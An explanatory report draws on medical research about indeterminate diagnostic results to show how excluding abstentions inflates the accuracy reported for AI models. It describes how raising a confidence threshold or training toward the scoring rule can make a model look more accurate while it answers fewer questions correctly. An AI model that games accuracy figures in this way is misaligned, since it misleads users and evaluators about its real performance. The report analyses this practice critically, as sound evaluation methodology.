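# Reporting abstentions honestly in AI accuracy claims: lessons from indeterminate diagnostic results

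## What is an indeterminate test result, and what is its counterpart in an AI model?

An indeterminate result is a medical test result that is neither positive nor negative. A blood value may fall between the healthy and diseased ranges, or a sample may spoil on the way to the laboratory. Such results are common. The EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results*, a guidance page for researchers who publish studies of diagnostic tests, cites frequencies of up to 40%. Anyone who measures a test's accuracy has to decide how to handle these results, and the decision changes the accuracy figure. Researchers who exclude them will usually report a higher accuracy than patients will get.

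Language models, which are AI systems that answer questions in ordinary text, raise the same problem. A model can abstain, meaning it declines to give an answer that can be marked right or wrong. A developer who reports accuracy only on the questions the model answered can raise the figure by having it answer fewer. Medical researchers have worked on their version of this problem since at least the 1980s, and their vocabulary applies surprisingly well to language models, though not completely.

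### How a study measures a test

A diagnostic accuracy study compares two procedures on the same people. The index test is the one whose accuracy the study measures, and the reference standard is the best available way to establish whether the disease is present. Shinkins notes in *The Evaluation and Expansion of Methodologies Relating to the Reporting and Analyses*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, that an ideal standard such as autopsy is seldom available and that the substitute may contain some error.

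Researchers then compare the two sets of results in a 2×2 table. Suppose 1,000 people take an index test, and 100 of them have the disease according to the reference standard.

| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 90 (true positives) | 45 (false positives) |
| Test negative | 10 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative, here 855 of 900, or 95%. Both are calculated from the columns of the table. A patient who has a test result needs the predictive values, which are calculated from the rows. Of the 135 people who tested positive, 90 have the disease, so the positive predictive value is 67%. Of the 865 who tested negative, 855 don't have it, so the negative predictive value is 99%. Predictive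 values depend heavily on how common the disease is. If one person in a hundred has it, the same sensitivity and specificity give a positive predictive value of about 15%.

The likelihood ratio of a result is the frequency of that result among people with the disease, divided by its frequency among people without it. A positive result in the example has a likelihood ratio of 90% over 5%, or 18. Multiplying the odds of disease before the test by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. In the example, a positive result changes the odds from 1 to 9 to 2 to 1, which is the same 67% probability as before. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

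### Results that fit neither row

The 2×2 table has no place for a result that is neither positive nor negative. In *Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results*, Simel, Feussner and colleagues (1987) observed that researchers either excluded patients with such results or put them in cells where they did not belong. They proposed adding a third row, for a total of six cells, and distinguished three types of result.

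An uninterpretable result comes from a test that did not meet the minimum conditions for an adequate test. An intermediate result has a likelihood ratio between those of a negative and a positive result, so it shifts the odds less than a clear result would. An indeterminate result, in the strict sense, has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and adds nothing to what the doctor already knew.

The arithmetic is easy to see if the laboratory in the example sets aside a middle band of readings.

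| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 80 | 9 |
| Middle band | 14 | 126 |
| Test negative | 6 | 765 |

The band holds 14% of the people with the disease and 14% of the people without it, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Of the 140 people in it, 14 (10%) have the disease, the same proportion as before the test. If 28 of the 100 people with the disease had fallen into the band, the likelihood ratio would be 2 and the chance of disease about 18%. A result in the band would then be an intermediate result, which is weak evidence but still something a doctor would want when deciding whether to order a second test.

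Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, treat the strictly indeterminate result as a special case of the intermediate one, which fits the definitions. Usage is looser in practice. *The Clinical Relevance of Methods for Handling Inconclusive Medical Test Results* records that other writers speak of grey, equivocal, uncertain or non-evaluable results, and the EQUATOR Network page applies "indeterminate" to any result that is neither positive nor negative. The rest of this report uses the word in that broad sense.

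For reporting, a coarser division is more useful. Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, separate invalid results, which give no usable reading, from valid ones, which give a sound reading that doesn't settle the diagnosis. A urine culture is invalid if bacteria have overgrown it because the sample sat too long in transport. The laboratory can ask for another sample and will probably get a proper result. An example of the valid kind comes from brain natriuretic peptide, a substance that doctors measure in breathless patients to check for heart failure. In one study, a value below 167 ng/L meant no heart failure and a value above 462 ng/L meant heart failure. A patient at 300 ng/L has a sound measurement but no diagnosis, and a second measurement should give the same result, apart from measurement error and changes over time.

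The two teams disagree about where invalid results belong. Simel and colleagues put all three types into the extra row. Shinkins and colleagues keep that row for valid results and want researchers to report invalid ones separately, with their causes. The second approach is more informative because readers can tell a test that often fails from one that works but often gives an inconclusive result.

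However, invalid results are not necessarily random. Shinkins and colleagues cite a study of heart ultrasound in which the chance of getting a readable image of the aortic valve was related to how heavily calcified the valve was. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Tests Assessing Ligamentous Injury* reviewed studies of physical ankle examination in which some patients had too much pain or swelling for the examiner to complete the test. Most clinicians would take that as a reason to suspect an injury.

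Finally, Stahlmann and colleagues call a result missing when none was recorded, for instance because the equipment was unavailable or the patient refused the procedure. They distinguish missing results from uninterpretable ones, where the test was performed.

### The ways a model fails to answer

In an AI evaluation, the model takes the place of the index test and the answer key takes the place of the reference standard. The answer key can itself be indeterminate for some questions. *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws its benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, from Japanese licensing examinations for health professions. It leaves out 93 questions that the health ministry had withdrawn or for which it had published no usable answer. Most question-answering benchmarks don't divide their questions into groups equivalent to "diseased" and "healthy", so a single accuracy figure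 replaces sensitivity and specificity.

Researchers disagree on what counts as abstaining. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query and gives three grounds for it: the question cannot be answered, the model is not confident enough, or an answer would conflict with human values such as safety or privacy. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the last ground and studies questions that have no definite answer. It counts a request for clarification as an abstention, along with "I don't know". Two teams could therefore correctly report different abstention rates for the same model on the same questions.

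The broad definition is safer for accuracy claims, because an unanswered question lowers coverage whatever the reason. The reasons are still worth distinguishing, and the medical categories help to do so.

| What happens | Nearest medical counterpart | Valid or invalid |
|---|---|---|
| The model declares that it does not know | A tissue sample whose features are neither clearly benign nor clearly malignant | Valid |
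| The system withholds an answer because a confidence score is too low | A blood value between the "rule out" and "rule in" cut-offs | Valid |
| The model asks for clarification | A biopsy with too few cells, where the doctor needs a new sample | Invalid; the fault is in the input |
| The output is empty, cut off or unparseable | A contaminated culture or an unreadable scan | Invalid; the fault is in the procedure |
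| The model refuses on policy grounds | A test not done because the patient declined it | Missing |

The row on confidence scores is the closest match. Many systems estimate how likely an answer is to be right and abstain when the estimate falls below a threshold. In that case the model has produced an answer, but the operator has chosen not to show it. Medicine's two cut-offs are the same kind of choice, and Shinkins and colleagues point out that the width of the inconclusive range between them depends on how much harm a false positive or a false negative would do.

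Clarification requests are harder to match with a diagnostic result. The thin biopsy seems closest, because the procedure worked but the input was inadequate. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a model trained to refuse questions that lack necessary information and then state what is missing. Given a word problem about drying times that contained no quantities, the comparison models invented times and calculated an answer, while the trained model named the missing values. A user who can supply those values loses one turn of conversation. In an automated test, nobody replies, so the request is recorded as a plain abstention.

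The policy refusal is the loosest match, because in medicine the patient declines, whereas here the system does. The reason for refusing has little to do with whether the model could have answered correctly, so these refusals are weak evidence about its knowledge, though they still leave the user without an answer.

Published evaluations often merge these rows. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) tested models on tax law questions and instructed them to return a dollar amount, or "null" if the facts did not determine one. It counted both deliberate nulls and outputs with no parseable number as abstentions. This is reasonable if formatting failures are rare, but otherwise a model that garbles its output will look cautious. Xun and colleagues list refusals, parse failures, server errors and missing outputs separately but score them all as wrong.

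Merging has a second drawback, because technical failures may not be random here either. A model that runs out of room for its answer was probably working on a long problem, and long problems tend to be hard. Dropping cut-off outputs as accidents would then remove difficult questions from the test, much as dropping unreadable heart images removes patients with calcified valves.

A laboratory report has a field for "inconclusive", but a model's reply is free text, so evaluators have to decide whether it contains an answer. Wen and colleagues describe partial abstentions, where a model says it cannot answer and then offers a guess. Most evaluators settle such cases with a rule or with a second model acting as judge, and neither is very reliable. The judge that Kirichenko and colleagues used was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean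 policy reports, counted a reply as a clean refusal if it contained a set phrase for "cannot be confirmed" and was under 400 characters long. On 80 replies to unanswerable questions, this rule agreed with human reviewers 67 times, while the AI judge's field for correct abstention agreed with them only 45 times. A reported abstention rate therefore includes errors in classifying replies.

### Four measures

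Four quantities describe how a model that may abstain has performed.

- Coverage is the share of all questions put to the model that it answers. Medicine's equivalent is test yield, the percentage of results that went into the accuracy calculation.
- Accuracy on answered questions is correct answers divided by answers given, with abstentions left out.
- Overall correct rate is correct answers divided by all questions asked. Shinkins and colleagues give the medical version under the name "effectiveness".
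- Forced-answer accuracy is the share of all questions the model gets right when it must answer every one.

The overall correct rate equals coverage (the share of questions answered) times accuracy on answered questions. Suppose a developer tests a model twice on the same 100 questions, first with a loose confidence threshold and then with a strict one.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
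| Questions answered | 80 | 40 |
| Correct answers | 64 | 38 |
| Coverage | 80% | 40% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 80% | 95% |
| Overall correct rate | 64% | 38% |
| Forced-answer accuracy | 70% | 70% |

The model is the same in each column. Accuracy on answered questions rises by 15 points because the system now withholds half of the answers it gave before, and 26 of those 40 were right. Whether the higher accuracy is worth losing those correct answers depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A surgeon might prefer the strict setting and a student the loose one. But a reader who sees only "95% accurate" cannot tell that the system withheld correct answers to reach that figure.

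### Where the comparison fails

Evaluators can usually make a model answer a question it has declined, whereas no instruction will produce a reading from a blurred scan. Xun and colleagues tried this with two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, which had declined some examination questions after the researchers removed the accompanying images. When told to guess anyway, the models answered 250 of 260 questions and 475 of 486. About 25% of these answers were correct, compared with about 20% expected from blind guessing. The refusals were therefore appropriate, and the forced answers were almost as uninformative as a test result with a likelihood ratio near 1. The finding covers only one model family and questions with missing images, so forced answers may be correct more often in other settings.

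The contrast with medicine is sharp only for invalid results. A laboratory can also force a decision on every valid reading, by replacing its two cut-offs with one. Forced-answer accuracy is the counterpart of a test's accuracy at that single cut-off. Developers can nearly always measure it, except where outputs fail or the model refuses on policy grounds, whereas medical researchers cannot get a decision from an unreadable scan.

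Training also affects how often a model abstains. A developer can train a model towards whatever the scoring rewards, whereas the way a study counts contaminated cultures does not change how often contamination occurs. When an abstention counts as an error, as in *JMed48k*, a blind guess among five options scores 20% on average and an abstention scores zero, so guessing always has the higher expected score. When the headline figure is accuracy on answered questions, the best policy is to abstain on every doubtful case.

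There is good evidence that training affects when a model abstains. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two early reasoning models, trained to work through problems step by step, with versions that lacked this training. The reasoning models were 24% worse on average at abstaining when they should. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that a single training example is enough to change when a reasoning model abstains. The wording of the prompt can also change how often a model abstains.

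Training a model to abstain can also change what it can solve. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) taught small models to choose, before attempting a problem, between solving it and handing it to a stronger system. The simplest method, training on the correct choice alone, left the models with on average 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct choices, kept performance at about its original level. Coverage figures can also mislead, because a model can attempt about the right number of problems but too often choose the wrong ones. In the same study, one model chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics problems, almost exactly the share it could solve (81.8%), but only 79% of its individual choices were right.

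The most important difference is that some questions put to a model have no answer. The 2×2 table assumes that every patient in a diagnostic study either has the disease or does not, although Shinkins notes the growing recognition of "pre-disease", a state between healthy and ill. Under that assumption, an indeterminate result is always a shortfall, even when it is reported honestly. For a model, abstaining can be the correct response. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. They distinguish six situations in which a model should abstain: nobody knows the answer, the question rests on a false premise, the facts may have changed since training, the answer depends on personal viewpoint, the context lacks a necessary detail, or the user's intention is unclear.

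Wen and colleagues therefore use a table with five cells. A model can answer an answerable question correctly, answer it wrongly or abstain. On an unanswerable question, it can only answer wrongly or correctly abstain. This last outcome has no medical equivalent, and it complicates the measures above. *MARO* used 90 answerable questions and 10 unanswerable ones. A perfect model would answer the 90 and decline the 10, giving it 90% coverage. A model with full coverage would make at least ten mistakes. The perfect model's overall correct rate would be 90% if only answers can count as correct and 100% if proper refusals count too, so anyone publishing this rate needs to state which rule they used. *MARO* handles this by coding refusals separately for the two groups and treating a clean refusal of an answerable question as a false refusal.

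That sorting requires someone to label each question in advance, and the labels do not always stay correct. Kirichenko and colleagues treated certain questions about current events as unanswerable because the correct answer had changed after the newest model's training data ended. A model that can search the web could answer many of them, so abstaining on those questions would be a failure for that model.

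## How much does accuracy rise when indeterminate results are left out?

How much accuracy rises depends on how many results researchers leave out and which patients they came from. Across 26 studies of a heart scan, leaving out the unreadable scans raised sensitivity by about five percentage points. In one arm of a Japanese drug trial, leaving out the indeterminate results would have raised accuracy by 35 points. Most of this is arithmetic that anyone can redo when a study publishes its full counts.

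### One bladder scan, three sets of figures

CT urography is an X-ray scan of the kidneys and bladder that doctors can use to look for bladder cancer. Shinkins and colleagues use it as their worked example, with results for 747 patients at a hospital clinic for people with blood in their urine.

| CT urography result | Cancer present | Cancer absent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 130 | 1 | 131 |
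| Inconclusive | 10 | 101 | 111 |
| Negative | 8 | 497 | 505 |
| Total | 148 | 599 | 747 |

The 111 inconclusive scans, 15% of the total, are valid results: the images were readable but did not settle the diagnosis.

| Rule for the 111 inconclusive scans | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave them out | 130/138 = 94% | 497/498 = 100% | 130/131 = 99% | 627/636 = 99% |
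| Count them as positive | 140/148 = 95% | 497/599 = 83% | 140/242 = 58% | 637/747 = 85% |
| Count them as errors | 130/148 = 88% | 497/599 = 83% | 130/232 = 56% | 627/747 = 84% |

The bottom row uses what researchers call an intention-to-diagnose analysis, which keeps every tested patient and counts each inconclusive result as wrong. Of the patients with inconclusive results, the 10 with cancer become false negatives and the 101 without it become false positives. The positive predictive value is then 130 ÷ (130 + 1 + 101), or 56%.

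Sensitivity is almost the same whether the inconclusive scans are left out or counted as positive. Specificity and the positive predictive value change much more, because 101 of the 111 patients did not have cancer. Leaving out the inconclusive scans removes nearly everyone the scan failed to clear.

Shinkins and colleagues consider using the scan in place of flexible cystoscopy, an examination of the bladder with a bendable camera. Doctors would not want to miss a cancer, so patients with inconclusive scans would still need rigid cystoscopy, a more invasive examination. These scans are therefore grouped with the positive ones. The hospital would then send 242 patients for rigid cystoscopy, and 102 of them would turn out not to have cancer, whereas a planner who relied on the 99% figure would have expected only one such patient.

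Overall accuracy is the simplest case because only the denominator changes. There are 627 correct results, out of 636 if the inconclusive scans are left out and out of 747 if they count as errors. The gap between the two accuracies equals the accuracy on conclusive results multiplied by the share of results left out, which here is 98.6% of 14.9%, or 14.7 points. The gap can therefore never be larger than the share left out, and for a very accurate test it is almost as large. A test that is right on 95% of its conclusive results and inconclusive 30% of the time gives a correct answer for 66.5% of patients.

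If the hospital counted all 111 inconclusive scans as negative, 728 of the 747 results would be correct, a flattering 97%, and the positive predictive value would return to 99%. But an inconclusive scan is weak evidence against cancer, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.4. Of the patients with inconclusive scans, 9% had cancer, compared with 20% of all 747. Doctors would therefore send home 18 patients with cancer instead of 8. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this harm because it gives a missed cancer the same weight as a needless cystoscopy.

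Shinkins and colleagues cite a similar case from knee imaging. Radiologists graded tears of the meniscus, a pad of cartilage, on a five-point scale. The scans' specificity was 94% or 47%, depending on which grades counted as positive.

### Recounting the studies of a heart scan

A single table could be unusual. Coronary CT angiography offers a broader check because many teams have tested it against the same reference standard. Doctors use this scan to look for narrowings in the arteries that supply the heart muscle. The reference standard is conventional coronary angiography, in which a doctor passes a thin tube into those arteries and injects dye. The CT scan is much less invasive, but a fast heartbeat, calcium deposits or a metal stent can make it unreadable.

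*Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise* (Schütz, 2013) is a Berlin medical thesis built on a 2012 article that Schütz wrote with two colleagues. Schütz searched for studies that had given every patient both procedures and found 120 eligible studies with 10,287 patients. Only 26 of them, with 2,298 patients, made it possible to calculate accuracy both with and without the unreadable scans. The pooled results are below, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

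| Pooled measure | Unreadable scans left out | Unreadable scans counted as errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 98.2% (96.7 to 99.1) | 92.7% (88.5 to 95.3) |
| Positive likelihood ratio | 9.1 (6.2 to 13.3) | 4.4 (3.3 to 6.0) |
| Negative likelihood ratio | 0.02 (0.01 to 0.04) | 0.09 (0.06 to 0.15) |

The 5.5-point fall in sensitivity means that the scan fails to identify 7.3% of diseased patients rather than 1.8%, which is four times as many. For a patient with a 50% chance of disease, the likelihood ratios imply that a positive scan raises the probability to 90% when indeterminate results are left out and to 81% when they are included. A negative scan lowers it to 2% and 8%, respectively.

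Under the stricter rule, which gives the 8% figure, the "negative" group includes diseased patients with unreadable scans, though no doctor would tell those patients that their arteries were clear. The 8% therefore describes the scan as a procedure offered to everyone. For someone who already has a readable, negative scan, the 2% is probably closer.

Ma, Suri and Chu analysed the same 26 studies under four counting rules in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* (2014). Their statistical model and estimates differ a little from Schütz's.

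| Rule for unreadable scans | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave them out | 98.0% | 87.4% | 88.4% | 97.8% |
| Count them as positive | 98.1% | 75.9% | 78.9% | 97.8% |
| Count them as negative | 91.7% | 89.0% | 88.4% | 92.1% |
| Count them as errors | 91.7% | 76.2% | 78.0% | 90.9% |

Counting every unreadable scan as positive lowers specificity but not sensitivity, while counting every one as negative does the reverse. A researcher who picks the rule after seeing the data can therefore protect whichever figure matters more for the claim, while still keeping every patient in the analysis. A study that reports including all patients also needs to state which rule it used.

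When unreadable scans count as errors, specificity falls by about 11 points and sensitivity by about 6. Judging from the pooled figures, scans failed in roughly 13% of people without the disease and 6% of people with it. Ma and colleagues object that counting failed scans as errors understates a test's accuracy if the scans fail for reasons unrelated to what they would have shown, but their table still shows how much the choice of rule changes the results.

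Readers can't tell from the published papers how far this result extends to the other 94 studies, because many diagnostic studies don't disclose how they handled indeterminate results. Accuracy would not fall in a study where every scan was readable, but it might fall further in one that dropped many scans without reporting how many.

Schütz and both co-authors later joined a larger collaboration that used the error rule for its main results. *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography* (Haase, Schlattmann and colleagues, 2019) pooled records of 5,332 patients from 65 studies and found a sensitivity of 95.2% and a specificity of 79.2%. *The effectiveness of coronary computed tomography angiography and functional testing* (Schlattmann, Wieske and colleagues, 2024) found 94.6% and 76.3% among 2,920 patients from the same consortium. The two analyses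 share patients, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

Even with unreadable scans counted as errors, the scan in the 2024 analysis was far better than exercise electrocardiography, a recording of the heart's electrical activity during exertion, which had a sensitivity of 54.9% and a specificity of 60.9%. The researchers still recommended the scan widely. Strict counting therefore doesn't make every test look useless, because a good test that seldom gives an unreadable result loses little accuracy under it.

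### Patients who are hard to scan

The difference is much larger when scans fail often. Gallo, Campanile and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography*, studied 95 patients at an Italian hospital who were due to have a heart valve replaced through a catheter. Such patients need a CT scan anyway to plan the procedure, and if it also showed that their coronary arteries were clear, they could avoid conventional angiography. But they were 78 years old on average, and many had calcified arteries or stents.

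The radiologist could not assess 78 of the 285 vessels. Accuracy was 87% without those vessels and 66% with them. For whole patients, 28 of 95 scans were unreadable, and accuracy was 85% without those scans and 67% with them. Heavy calcification accounted for 11 of the 28 unreadable scans, stents for 8 and motion for 5.

The lower figures are still higher than an intention-to-diagnose analysis would give, because Gallo and colleagues counted unreadable vessels as positive. An unreadable vessel that really was narrowed therefore counted as correct. For patients, the published percentages imply that 57 of the 67 readable scans were correct. Conventional angiography found a serious narrowing in 7 of the 28 patients with unreadable scans, and adding those 7 gives 64 of 95, or 67%. If all 28 had counted as errors, accuracy would have been 57 of 95, or 60%. The same calculation for vessels gives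 about 63% instead of 66%.

The negative predictive value for patients was 97% under both counts, and Gallo and colleagues stress how stable it was. The counting rule guarantees this stability, because the negative predictive value covers only patients with a negative result, and counting every unreadable scan as positive adds nobody to that group. The share of patients who benefit does change. The percentages imply that 39 patients had a negative scan, which is 58% of the patients with readable scans but only 41% of all patients. A hospital would need to know the second figure, and Gallo and colleagues do give it, estimating that about 40% of patients could avoid conventional angiography.

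The study is small and comes from one hospital. For 51 of the patients, the CT scan took place after the conventional angiogram, so the radiologist may have known the angiogram result. Gallo and colleagues found consistent results after removing those patients. Such knowledge could inflate all the accuracy figures, but it would affect the differences between them less, because those come mainly from the number of unreadable scans.

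An older trial shows an even wider gap. In *A randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled, phase II dose-finding study*, Jinzaki, Hirano and colleagues (2013) tested landiolol, a short-acting drug that slows the heart, which makes the picture less blurred. Patients at 18 Japanese centres received either a placebo or one of two doses just before the scan.

| | Placebo | Higher dose |
| --- | --- | --- |
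| Patients | 58 | 53 |
| Readable scans | 34 (59%) | 41 (77%) |
| Correct results | 29 | 39 |
| Accuracy on readable scans | 85% | 95% |
| Correct results among all patients | 50% | 74% |

In the placebo group, 34 of the 58 patients had readable scans, and the scan gave a correct result for 29 of them. Its accuracy was 85% if unreadable scans are left out and 50% if they are included. The trial enrolled only people with a fast heartbeat, between 70 and 90 beats a minute, so scans were probably unreadable more often than in ordinary practice.

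Leaving out failures can also hide an improvement that consists of failing less often. The higher dose raised accuracy by 10 points among readable scans, but it raised the share of correct results by 24 points among all patients, because much of the drug's benefit came from making scans readable. Neither sensitivity nor specificity differed significantly between the two groups, because Jinzaki and colleagues calculated both from readable scans only. The difference in correct results among all patients was significant.

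The size of the gap also depends on whether researchers count patients, coronary arteries, or the segments into which radiologists divide each artery. In the placebo group, accuracy on readable segments was 98%, and 84% of all segments had a correct result. For arteries the figures were 95% and 71%, and for patients 85% and 50%. One blurred segment can prevent radiologists from ruling out disease in a patient, even if the other segments are sharp. Counting segments or arteries makes the scan look more accurate and reliable than it is for a patient.

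Even the larger "all segments" denominators are incomplete. Before calculating these figures, the researchers removed 172 heavily calcified segments from the placebo group, along with segments too narrow to judge.

### When the ranking changes

Leaving out indeterminate results matters most when someone is choosing between tests, because tests differ in how many cases they leave indeterminate. In *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound*, Soccio, Di Napoli and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of judging whether a growth on or near an ovary was malignant. The study covered 300 growths and used laboratory examination after surgery as the reference standard.

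One method was the judgement of an expert who performed the ultrasound. Two were established aids: the Simple Rules, a checklist of ultrasound features that leaves some growths unclassified, and ADNEX, a statistical model. The remaining two used OpenAI's GPT-5, which received a written description of the growth but no images. In one version the description covered shape, size and blood flow, and in the other it also included the level of CA125, a blood marker for ovarian cancer.

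| Method | Verdicts given | Correct | Accuracy on verdicts given | Correct among all 300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert | 300 | 262 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| ADNEX | 300 | 224 | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5 with CA125 | 287 | 224 | 78.0% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5 without CA125 | 273 | 220 | 80.6% | 73.3% |
| Simple Rules | 226 | 200 | 88.5% | 66.7% |

The Simple Rules rank last in accuracy on all 300 growths, but first, slightly ahead of the expert, when they are scored only on the 226 they could classify. That comparison is unfair to the expert, whose score also includes the 74 growths the rules could not classify. Of those 74, 51 were malignant, a clearly higher proportion than among all 300. The expert might well have scored above 87% on the other 226.

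Leaving out indeterminate results also reverses the order of the two GPT-5 versions. With the blood marker, the model gave 4 more correct verdicts and 10 more wrong ones, so its accuracy on the verdicts it gave fell from 80.6% to 78.0%. With only 300 growths and one attempt at each, the difference between the two versions could easily be due to chance. Soccio and colleagues reported accuracy over all 300 growths as their main analysis and accuracy on the verdicts given as a secondary one, so readers can see both rankings.

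The same pattern appears outside medicine. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) compares three ways of deciding whether an automated job interview system has enough evidence to score a candidate's response. It measures error as the rate of disagreement among only the responses that the system scored.

| Method | Coverage | Disagreement among scored responses | Scored without disagreement, of all responses |
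| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scoring only | 71.3% | 1.95% | 69.9% |
| Combined method | 85.2% | 3.80% | 82.0% |
| Evidence-aware | 92.6% | 4.50% | 88.4% |

The final column is derived from the other two and reverses the ranking of the methods. The method with the lowest disagreement also leaves the most responses unscored. *When AI Should Not Decide* warns against taking low disagreement as a sign of better assessment, because each method kept a different set of responses and the strictest may have dropped the difficult cases.

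### One system, many accuracies

In most of the medical examples, researchers couldn't control the number of failures, such as how many scans were blurred in the landiolol trial. But a developer whose system abstains below a confidence threshold can choose how often it abstains, even after seeing the results.

The arithmetic is short. Suppose a system answers a share *c* of all questions, and a fraction *A* of its answers are right. The developer raises the threshold, so that the system withholds a further share *w* of all questions, on which a fraction *a* of its answers would have been right. Two things follow:

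- Accuracy on answered questions changes from *A* to (*cA* − *wa*) ÷ (*c* − *w*). This is higher than before whenever *a* is less than *A*.
- The overall correct rate changes from *cA* to *cA* − *wa*. It can fall or stay the same, but it can never rise.

Withholding answers raises accuracy whenever the withheld answers are right less often than the average answer, even if most of them are right. For example, a system that is 90% accurate can raise that figure by withholding answers that are right 85% of the time.

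*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested Qwen-7B, a fairly small language model, on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With one of the confidence scores tested, the error rate was 37.5% when the model answered 80% of the questions and 25.7% when it answered 50%.

| | 80% coverage | 50% coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 62.5% | 74.3% |
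| Overall correct rate | 50.0% | 37.2% |

Accuracy on answered questions rises by almost 12 points, while the overall correct rate falls by almost 13. By these rates, about 43% of the answers given at one setting but withheld at the other were right. A developer could truthfully report the model's accuracy on these questions as 62.5%, 74.3% or many figures in between.

Raising the threshold improves accuracy only if the confidence score tends to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* found that a smaller Qwen model, asked to check its own answers on TruthfulQA, never reached a low error rate at any useful level of coverage. The choice of score also matters, since having Qwen-7B check its own answers on TruthfulQA worked less well than the score used in the table above.

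On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, self-checking worked much better for the same model. With self-checking, Qwen-7B could answer 46.3% of the questions while keeping its error rate to 10%. With a simpler score, based on the average probability that the model gave to the words of its answer, it could answer 0.9%.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that accuracy over answered questions does not account for the coverage lost when a system abstains. Two systems could therefore both be labeled "90% accurate", even though one answers nearly half of the questions and the other answers fewer than one in a hundred.

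## Is it ever right to leave them out, or to count them as errors?

Both choices can be right, depending on what the accuracy figure is for. Leaving out failed tests gives the accuracy of the test when it works, while counting them as errors gives the share of patients who get a correct result. Statisticians have argued mainly about a third figure, the accuracy the test would have had if it had never failed. Neither rule gives that figure without an assumption about the missing results. Medical researchers can seldom check this assumption, but people who evaluate language models usually can, by making the model answer the questions it declined.

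### Three patterns of failure

Begg, Greenes and Iglewicz described three patterns of uninterpretable results in 1986. Stahlmann and colleagues match these patterns to the classes statisticians use for missing data in general in their 2023 review.

In the simplest pattern, tests fail at random. A laboratory can lose a sample, or skin bacteria can contaminate a urine culture, and either could happen to any patient.

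Failure can also depend on disease status alone. The test then fails more often in people with the disease than in people without it, or the reverse, but the failures within each group are a fair sample of that group. In an example Ma and colleagues take from Begg's paper, doctors inject dye through the liver to X-ray the bile ducts, and the images are more often uninterpretable in people who don't have the disease.

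In the most troublesome pattern, whether the test fails also depends on the result it would have given. Stahlmann, Kellerhuis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of methods to handle missing values in a continuous index test*, give the example of a questionnaire for mental illness that severely impaired patients refuse to complete. Their scores are missing because they would have been high.

The made-up test from the first section shows why the pattern matters. It had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and one person in ten had the disease. Suppose it now sometimes fails. Each cell below gives sensitivity first, then specificity.

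| Who has a failed test | Failures left out | Failures counted as errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% of everyone, at random | 90%, 95% | 72%, 76% |
| 40% of people with the disease, 20% of people without it | 90%, 95% | 54%, 76% |
| 20% of everyone, including 80% of those the test would have got wrong | 97.5%, 98.8% | 78%, 79% |

When failures are random or depend only on disease status, leaving them out gives the right figures, because correct and incorrect results drop out in equal proportion within each group. In the bottom row, leaving them out removes most of the results that would have been wrong, so the test looks better than it is. Counting failures as errors gives figures below 90% and 95% in every row.

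The positive predictive value is more easily distorted. It stays at the original 67% when failures are random, but falls to 60% in the middle row because people with the disease were left out at twice the rate of the others.

Researchers can't tell from a study's results which row it belongs in. They can check whether failures were more common in older or heavier patients and ask why each test failed. But they would need the missing results to settle the matter, and Stahlmann and colleagues conclude in the 2023 review that researchers can't fully verify any assumption about those results.

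### The case against counting failures as errors

Schütz recommended the intention-to-diagnose analysis because it gives "a more realistic picture" of what a test can do. Ma and colleagues replied that it makes tests look worse than they are.

Their argument treats a failed test as a missing value. Write *T* for the result the test gives or would have given, *D* for disease status and *M* for whether the result is missing. If failure depends only on disease status, then *T* and *M* are independent once *D* is known, and

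P(*T* positive | *D* present, not missing) = P(*T* positive | *D* present).

The left side is the sensitivity that researchers calculate after leaving out the failures, and the right side is the sensitivity of a test that never fails. The same reasoning holds for specificity, and therefore for the likelihood ratios, which depend only on sensitivity and specificity. It does not hold for predictive values, which also depend on how common the disease is among the patients who remain.

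For each setting, Ma and colleagues then simulated 5,000 meta-analyses of 30 studies each, with a true sensitivity of 0.7, a true specificity of 0.9 and disease in 25% of patients. The table shows the error of each estimate as a percentage of the true value.

| Tests that fail | Sensitivity, left out | Sensitivity, counted as errors | Specificity, left out | Specificity, counted as errors | Positive predictive value, left out |
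| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% of diseased, 10% of healthy | −0.3% | −12.6% | −0.1% | −11.9% | −0.3% |
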